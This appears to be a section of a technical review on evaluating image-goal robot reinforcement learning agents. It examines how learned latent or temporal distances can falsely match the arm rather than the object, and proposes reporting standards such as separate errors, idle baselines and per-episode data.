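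### What the recordings leave out

The distance depends on the policy that gathered the data. Mendonca and colleagues argue that LEXA's estimates approach the length of the shortest route as its policy improves, and Hartikainen and colleagues prove a similar result for DDL under certain assumptions. With a fixed dataset, the policy that gathered the data cannot improve. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning also recovers the distance under that policy rather than the shortest distance.

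Recordings also give little information about how many steps separate frames that never appear in the same episode. Suppose one recording pushes the puck from the left of the table to the middle in 20 steps, and another pushes it from the middle to the right in 20. Regression has no training pair that runs from left to right. Negative sampling makes this worse by labeling such a pair as far apart, when the robot could cover the distance in about 40 steps. Bai and Xiong acknowledge that their negatives include such mistakes.

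Q-learning can join the two recordings at the middle. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) gets a similar effect by building the triangle inequality into the network:

d(left, right) ≤ d(left, middle) + d(middle, right) = 40.

Either way, the two middle frames have to match. If the hand ends the first recording on one side of the puck and begins the second on the other, the data must also include the hand moving around the puck.

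The learned distance may also be unreliable for a user's photograph if it shows a scene the robot has never produced. Hartikainen and colleagues warn that a learned distance is meaningful only on scenes like those it was trained on, and they choose goals from the agent's own past images.

### False matches that survive a temporal distance

Whether the arm still dominates the distance to the goal depends largely on how often the training data show it moving the puck. Suppose that, among pairs of frames with the hand in the same pose, the puck is unmoved in 95%, which are 4 steps apart on average, and has moved in the other 5%, which are 40 steps apart on average. A regression network that ignores the puck predicts 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 5.8 steps for all of them. It therefore predicts about the same distance when the hand is at its goal pose but the puck is in the wrong place as when the puck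 is in place and the hand is 5 steps away. The loss penalises this error, but the network can only correct it if its input shows the puck clearly enough.

MBOLD addresses this with arm-matched goals, which make the arm's position uninformative in half of the training examples but also make arm placement less precise. LEXA takes its negatives from other trajectories without matching the arm, so the arm alone is often enough to tell that two frames come from different trajectories.

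A threshold on temporal distance can accept an unfinished task even if the distance is exact. Suppose the goal photograph shows the puck at its target with the hand beside it. If the puck is 10 cm short and the hand is right behind it, the scene is two steps from the goal. If the puck is on its target but the hand is at the other end of the table, the scene is 20 steps away. A threshold of three steps accepts the unfinished task and rejects the finished one. Even a threshold of one step would be too loose, because one step moves the puck 5 cm and the tolerance is 4 cm.

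Step counts separate success from failure less well when the object takes only a few steps to change. Turning on a light takes a step or two once the finger is at the switch, so a dark kitchen with the arm in position may score almost as well as a lit one. The assumption that objects take many steps to move holds for a puck that must cross the table, but not for a switch, a button or a block that needs a final nudge.

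Before training a policy on the learned distance, an auditor can test it on the crossed images from the audit. The distance to the goal should be many steps for the scene with the misplaced puck and only a few for the scene with the misplaced arm. If the order is wrong, the recordings probably need to show more contact with the puck. If the order is right but small misplacements of the puck barely change the distance, the puck's position is a better guide for the last few centimetres, provided the agent can measure it.

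## How papers report latent scores and true success

An audit for false matches records the agent's own latent score and a measurement of the real outcome for each episode. Most papers on image-goal agents publish only the outcome measurement. They also differ in what they measure, when, and for which goals, and with some of these choices readers can't tell from the published numbers whether the object moved.

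### What eight papers measured

The table below covers eight papers from 2018 to 2026. DISCERN, from *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), learns an embedding that places the last image of an episode close to that episode's goal image and far from other images. *LEAF* (Bharadhwaj, Garg and Shkurti, 2020) describes an agent that first travels to the edge of the region it can reliably reach, then explores from there. The Skew-Fit row comes from the original *Skew-Fit* paper (2019), which predates the hurdle tasks. DPN is the distributional planning network that Yu and colleagues trained on random robot movements. The last row covers the planning experiments in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*.

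| Agent | Training signal | Test in simulation | Test on a physical robot | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIG (2018) | VAE latent distance | Final distance of the objects and the arm from their goals | Curve of latent reward, then 15 puck distances by hand | 5 |
| DISCERN (2018) | Cosine similarity of the last image to the goal | Share of goals with every controllable dimension within 10% of its range at the last frame | None | 5 |
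| Skew-Fit (2019) | VAE latent distance | Final distance from the true goal state | Door success by eye, 5 goals per evaluation | 6 |
| DPN (2019) | Distance in an embedding trained to recover actions | True distance from the goal, averaged over tasks | Final true distance in 3 rollouts | Not stated with the results |
| ROLL (2020) | Latent distance of the object alone | Final object error only | None | 6 |
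| LEAF (2020) | VAE latent distance | Final puck error; puck and hand together in one task | Peg insertion, without a latent reward | 3 |
| LEXA (2021) | Cosine or temporal distance | Success at the final step, within 10 cm for blocks | None | 3 |
| LeWorldModel in TwoRoom (2026) | Prediction of the next embedding | Share of 50 episodes that reach the goal | None | 1 per set of weights |

None of these papers uses the latent score to measure success in simulation. They test success with the simulator's record of where everything is, which is hidden from the agent. A false match therefore can't count as a success if the test measures the object alone.

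Physical robots are harder to test because the true state is unknown. For RIG's physical pushing task, Nair and colleagues had no puck positions during training, so their learning curve plots the latent reward in test episodes. The reward rose steadily, but it could also rise for an agent that was only learning to match the arm. The puck's final distance from its target is stronger evidence. Over 15 rollouts, it was 4.5 ± 2.5 cm for RIG and 14.9 ± 5.4 cm for the HER baseline. The ± figures are standard deviations over rollouts, so they show how consistently one policy behaved, not how a second training run would turn out.

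LEAF's physical result provides no evidence about latent rewards, although it appears alongside image-based experiments. LEAF labels the peg task image-based in an appendix heading, but describes the agent as receiving the position and velocity of its hand. The reward was the negative true distance from the peg to the hole, with a penalty of 10 for a collision and 1 for a contact.

### Adding the arm's error to the object's

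If a test covers both the arm and the puck, as RIG's simulated test does, and adds their errors together, three very different agents would get the same score.

| What the agent does | Arm error (cm) | Puck error (cm) | Sum | Joint distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks the arm and ignores the puck | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivers the puck and leaves the arm elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Gets halfway with both | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |

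The joint distance, √(arm² + puck²), is the Euclidean distance over all the coordinates together. It is smallest for the agent that half-finished both jobs, and it still doesn't distinguish the first two agents. A user who cares about the puck would accept only the second.

Combining the arm and puck errors also distorts learning curves. If the arm and puck both start 10 cm out of place, an agent that learns to match only the arm halves the total error, from 20 cm to 10 cm, without moving the puck.

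Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the joint distance in the Push and Reach task, where the arm has to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. Counting the hand's position is reasonable because it is part of the task. They report that the competing agents managed either the push or the reach but not both, which suggests that some of them matched the hand and left the puck. The curves can't show which agent did what, so readers have to rely on a few pictures of final scenes. On the ordinary pushing task, where the test measures only the puck, LEAF's advantage over Skew-Fit was not statistically significant. LEAF did better than the others at pushing a puck along a narrow corridor, which is also scored on the puck alone, so the joint score can't account for all of its advantage.

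DISCERN's test requires every controllable dimension to be within 10% of its range, so a perfect match in one can't compensate for a large error in another. Because a single success rate would not show which dimension failed, *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* also gives the success rate for each dimension. These rates show a failure much like arm matching in tasks that have no arm. In cartpole, where a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In a task where a finger can turn a free-spinning piece, it reliably matched the finger's pose but ignored the piece. As with an arm and a puck, the motors move the matched part directly and the unmatched part only through it.

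Requiring an agent to match everything at once can also make it look worse than it is, as happened with DINO-WM when Jia and colleagues counted the pusher's position on Push-T. Reporting the two errors side by side avoids both problems and still lets readers add them up.

### Tolerances and starting distances

Mendonca and colleagues count a block-moving goal as achieved if every block ends within 10 cm of its goal position. On the table with the 8 cm puck, that tolerance would accept a puck that doesn't overlap its target. In LEXA's kitchen, they set the tolerance for each object by inspecting images. They call the kitchen test strict because the robot must also not disturb any other object.

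How generous a tolerance is depends on where the object starts. In Skew-Fit's pushing task, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the puck starts in the middle of a 30 by 20 cm area that contains all the targets. If the targets are spread evenly, the share within 10 cm of the start is

π · 10² / (30 · 20) ≈ 52%.

An agent that never touched the puck would therefore succeed half the time. With a tolerance of 4 cm, it would succeed 8% of the time. LEXA's blocks may start farther from their goals than the puck does, so the calculation doesn't apply directly to its results. But a published success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for an agent that does nothing.

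Average errors also need to be compared with the error of an untouched puck, which here is roughly 9.7 cm. The comparison table that Mendonca and colleagues reprint lists DISCERN at 9.4 cm and two variants of RIG with other exploration methods at 8.8 cm. These errors are so close to 9.7 cm that the agents probably pushed the puck very little, or as often away from the target as towards it. The table has no row for an idle agent, so a reader could mistake these agents for mediocre pushers.

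*Skew-Fit* also reports how many times each agent lifted the object during training, a measure that is hard to satisfy by matching only the arm. In the pickup task, most methods have final errors between about 3 and 4 cm, which makes them hard to tell apart. The lift counts show that most of these agents picked up the object at a nearly constant rate after the first 100,000 steps, and only Skew-Fit lifted it substantially more often as training went on. Contacts and lifts are easy to count in simulation, and the counts can show early in training that an agent is neglecting the object.

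### How the test goals were chosen

A success rate doesn't show whether the test goals were too easy. Skew-Fit's simulated tests draw goals evenly from all valid states, including those far from the start. Many of the agents it was compared with had practised only on goals near the start, with the puck where it began or the door closed. Testing only on such goals would have hidden most of the difference between those agents and Skew-Fit.

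DISCERN generated its 100 robot goals by taking random actions for 25 steps from the start. Random movement rarely goes far, so an idle agent might already meet some of these goals. For cartpole, DISCERN started from an upright pole to get more varied goals. Mendonca and colleagues later tried to repeat the test, but the original goals were not available, and following the published procedure did not produce similar ones. Their goals showed the pole swung higher, and they suspect that their set was harder. LEXA achieved 35.9% of the new cartpole goals, and DISCERN achieved 21.3% of the original ones. Mendonca and colleagues also stopped their single training run early, and they warn against using these numbers for rigorous comparisons.

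Goals can differ between experiments even within one paper. Nair and colleagues ran one of RIG's ablations on a pushing task with the goal area reduced to three quarters of its width, which they describe as slightly easier. The errors from that ablation aren't directly comparable with those in the main results.

Arm matching is easier to see when the goal image shows the hand away from the object, as it was for Skew-Fit in the hurdle tasks in *ROLL*. A paper that also uses goal images with the hand beside the object should report results for each kind separately.

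### The final frame, the best checkpoint and the step budget

Most of the eight papers score the last frame of an episode, which is the right choice because a goal image shows how things should look at the end.

Reported success also depends on when in training it is measured. Mendonca and colleagues' main table for LEXA gives success rates at the end of training. Their appendix says that the heat maps of individual tasks show performance at the best time step, but the heat map captions call it final performance. The best time step is probably the best point in training, though it could be the best step of an episode.

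Reporting the best of several evaluations inflates the success rate even if the policy never improved. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of episodes throughout training, and the experimenters evaluate it ten times with ten episodes each. The best of the ten scores will be 64% on average. With 100 episodes in each evaluation, it will be about 47%. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of episodes and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

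Choosing a checkpoint by its latent score can also introduce a false match. In their physical experiments, Yu and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest reward under the learned embedding, then measured true distances in three rollouts of that policy. This is a realistic test, because a user without a sensor for the object would have to choose the same way. Suppose one checkpoint positions the arm perfectly but fails to deliver the puck, while another delivers the puck but leaves the arm slightly off. A reward that depends more on the arm's position will select the first. Choosing by the true score would select the second and make the system look better than it would be for that user.

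The goal distance and the number of steps allowed can determine whether a new method appears to help. The LeWorldModel planner has two published test protocols. The one in the code repository sets the goal 25 recorded frames ahead and allows 50 steps, while the one in the original paper's appendix sets it 100 frames ahead and allows 150. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports results for both protocols and a third combination, all with the same weights.

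| Goal and budget | Latent distance | Learned step count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames ahead, 50 steps | 94% | 98% |
| 100 frames ahead, 150 steps | 26% | 98% |
| 100 frames ahead, 50 steps | 20% | 92% |

If a paper used only the first protocol, replacing the latent distance would appear to make little difference. The far goals are also less varied than they seem. The recorded episodes are at most 101 frames long, so a goal 100 frames ahead always pairs the first frame of a full-length episode with its last.

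A short step limit also favours parked arms if the test adds the puck and hand errors. In the earlier parked-arm example, pushing the puck 20 cm to its target and returning the hand took 20 steps. If the episode ends after 15 steps, the puck is on its target but the hand is still 25 cm from its pictured pose, so the total error is 25 cm. An arm that never moved has a total error of 20 cm and ranks higher.

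### Training runs and test episodes

Retraining an agent with a different random seed can produce a very different policy, so the number of training runs limits how far a comparison between methods can be trusted. DISCERN tests each policy on 100 goals with 20 trials each. These 2,000 episodes measure each policy precisely, but the comparison between methods still rests on only five training runs per method.

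Summary statistics can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues plot the median of six runs with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If five runs left the puck 2 cm from its target and the sixth left it 10 cm away, the median and the whole band would be at 2 cm, while the mean would be 3.3 cm. If two runs had ended 10 cm away, the median would still be 2 cm, but the band would reach up to about 8 cm. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical run, but six runs are few enough to plot individually.

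Tests on physical robots usually have very few episodes. *Skew-Fit* evaluated its physical door-opening agent on five goals after every seven and a half minutes of practice. The experimenters judged success by eye from the last frame because they couldn't easily measure the door's angle. The paper reports a 95% success rate, which must combine at least four evaluations because five goals can only give multiples of 20%. If it is 19 successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. Yu and colleagues used three rollouts per policy. A policy that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight.

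Planners that share the same frozen model offer a cheaper way to gain precision. Singh ran both costs on the same 50 start and goal pairs, so the difficulty of a given pair affects both equally. The comparison then depends only on the pairs where one cost succeeded and the other failed. If there are n such pairs and the less successful cost won b of them, the exact two-sided McNemar test gives

p = 2 · Σ from k = 0 to b of C(n, k) / 2ⁿ,

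with a maximum of 1. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. For the goals 25 frames ahead, the new cost won three pairs and lost one, so p = 0.625 and the apparent gain could easily be luck. For the goals 100 frames ahead with 150 steps, it won 37 and lost one, and p is about 3 in 10 billion. The test covers only luck in the choice of episodes, since each set of weights came from a single training run.

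### Both scores for the same episodes

None of the eight papers lists the latent score and the true error of each test episode side by side in its main results, though three come close. RIG reports both measures on the physical robot, but it gives latent scores for the learning curve and puck distances for the 15 rollouts at the end. Wang and colleagues plot the two measures against each other for sets of camera images, without running episodes.

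Yu and colleagues come closest. In their simulated rope task, they trained one policy on each of four distances: DPN, a VAE, pixel error and an inverse model, a network that predicts the actions taken between two images. They then scored every policy's trajectory with all four distances, scaled to a common range, and showed the images next to the curves. The inverse model's and the VAE's distances fell to about zero once the gripper reached its position in the goal image, although the rope was untouched. DPN's distance fell only when the rope took the shape in the goal image. Judged only by its lowest scaled distance, the inverse model appeared to do better than DPN.

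This is a false match, since the curve shows a small latent distance while the pictures show the rope untouched. A separate figure reports the measured rope error as an average over four tasks, so a reader can't match it to these trajectories. The two distances behaved similarly on a physical robot that had to push a stuffed animal. The inverse model's distance was already small for the early images, so the agent earned reward for doing nothing, and it pushed the toy to the middle of the table at best.

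Outside these eight, the paper on CC-RIG reported latent distances and physical errors for the same ten tests, as one summary figure per agent. The graph-cost study of TwoRoom reported both the cost ranking and the true distance for three failed episodes. These samples are too small to estimate a false-match rate. The eight papers are also not a random sample, so the count shows that the practice is uncommon among well-known image-goal agents, but not how common it is across the literature.

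One reason to omit latent distances is that they can't be compared between agents with different encoders. Another is that true error is enough to decide which of two agents moves pucks better. But a user who puts the agent to work usually has no measurement of the object. If the agent's own score decides when the task is done, the user needs to know how often that score is wrong, which the average true error doesn't show. Calculating this requires both the latent and true scores for each episode, which any simulation has already computed.

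### What a report should contain

A paper on an image-goal agent would let readers check for false matches if it contained the following.

- **Separate errors.** Give the object's final error and the arm's final error in their own columns, in centimetres or degrees, with the tolerance that defines success.
- **The latent score from the same frame.** Divide it by the threshold ε, so that 0.8 means inside the threshold for any encoder, and state how ε was set.
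- **An idle baseline.** Report how an agent that never moves would score on the same goals.
- **The goals.** Release the images, or at least state how far each object starts from its target and how many pictures show the hand away from it.
- **The test rules.** State the step budget, which frame counts, and how the experimenters picked the checkpoint.
- **Every training run.** Show each run's result, and say which comparisons used the same start and goal pairs.
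- **One row per episode.** Publish the raw file, from which readers can compute the false-match rate at any threshold they like.

A raw file with one row per episode matters more than any summary, because a false-match rate depends on the threshold ε. An author who has to publish a rate could pick the ε that makes it look small. With the raw file, readers can compute the rate at other thresholds.

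### The case against requiring all of it on physical robots

Repeated training takes the most time of any item on the list. Yu and colleagues trained their physical reaching policies for about 300 episodes, or three hours, and their pushing policies for about 400, which probably took around four hours. Training five pushing policies for each of two rewards would need about 40 hours on the robot, plus the day they spent collecting the random movements that both embeddings share. A small laboratory with one arm might give up the physical experiment instead, which would be a loss because simulations rarely include the changing daylight and reflections that can distort an image distance.

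The difficulty of measurement is a weaker objection for a puck, whose distance someone can read off a ruler in seconds, than for other objects. A door's angle, a towel's fold or a stuffed animal's pose takes more work to measure. Requiring sensors on every object would also undo much of the appeal of learning from a camera alone. A false-match rate from ten physical episodes would be too imprecise to be useful.

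These objections support different standards for simulated and physical experiments. In simulation, the only good reason to omit anything on the list is the computing time for extra runs, which can be large. The LEXA experiments took about 200 GPU-days with three runs per agent. For a physical robot, a reasonable minimum is one trained policy per method, 10 to 20 measured episodes, and the latent score of each episode from the agent's log.

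Nair and colleagues had nearly met this standard by 2018. They measured 15 puck distances by hand for each policy, and their program could compute the latent distance from the final camera image of each rollout. Publishing the latent distances too would have added one column of 15 numbers for each policy.
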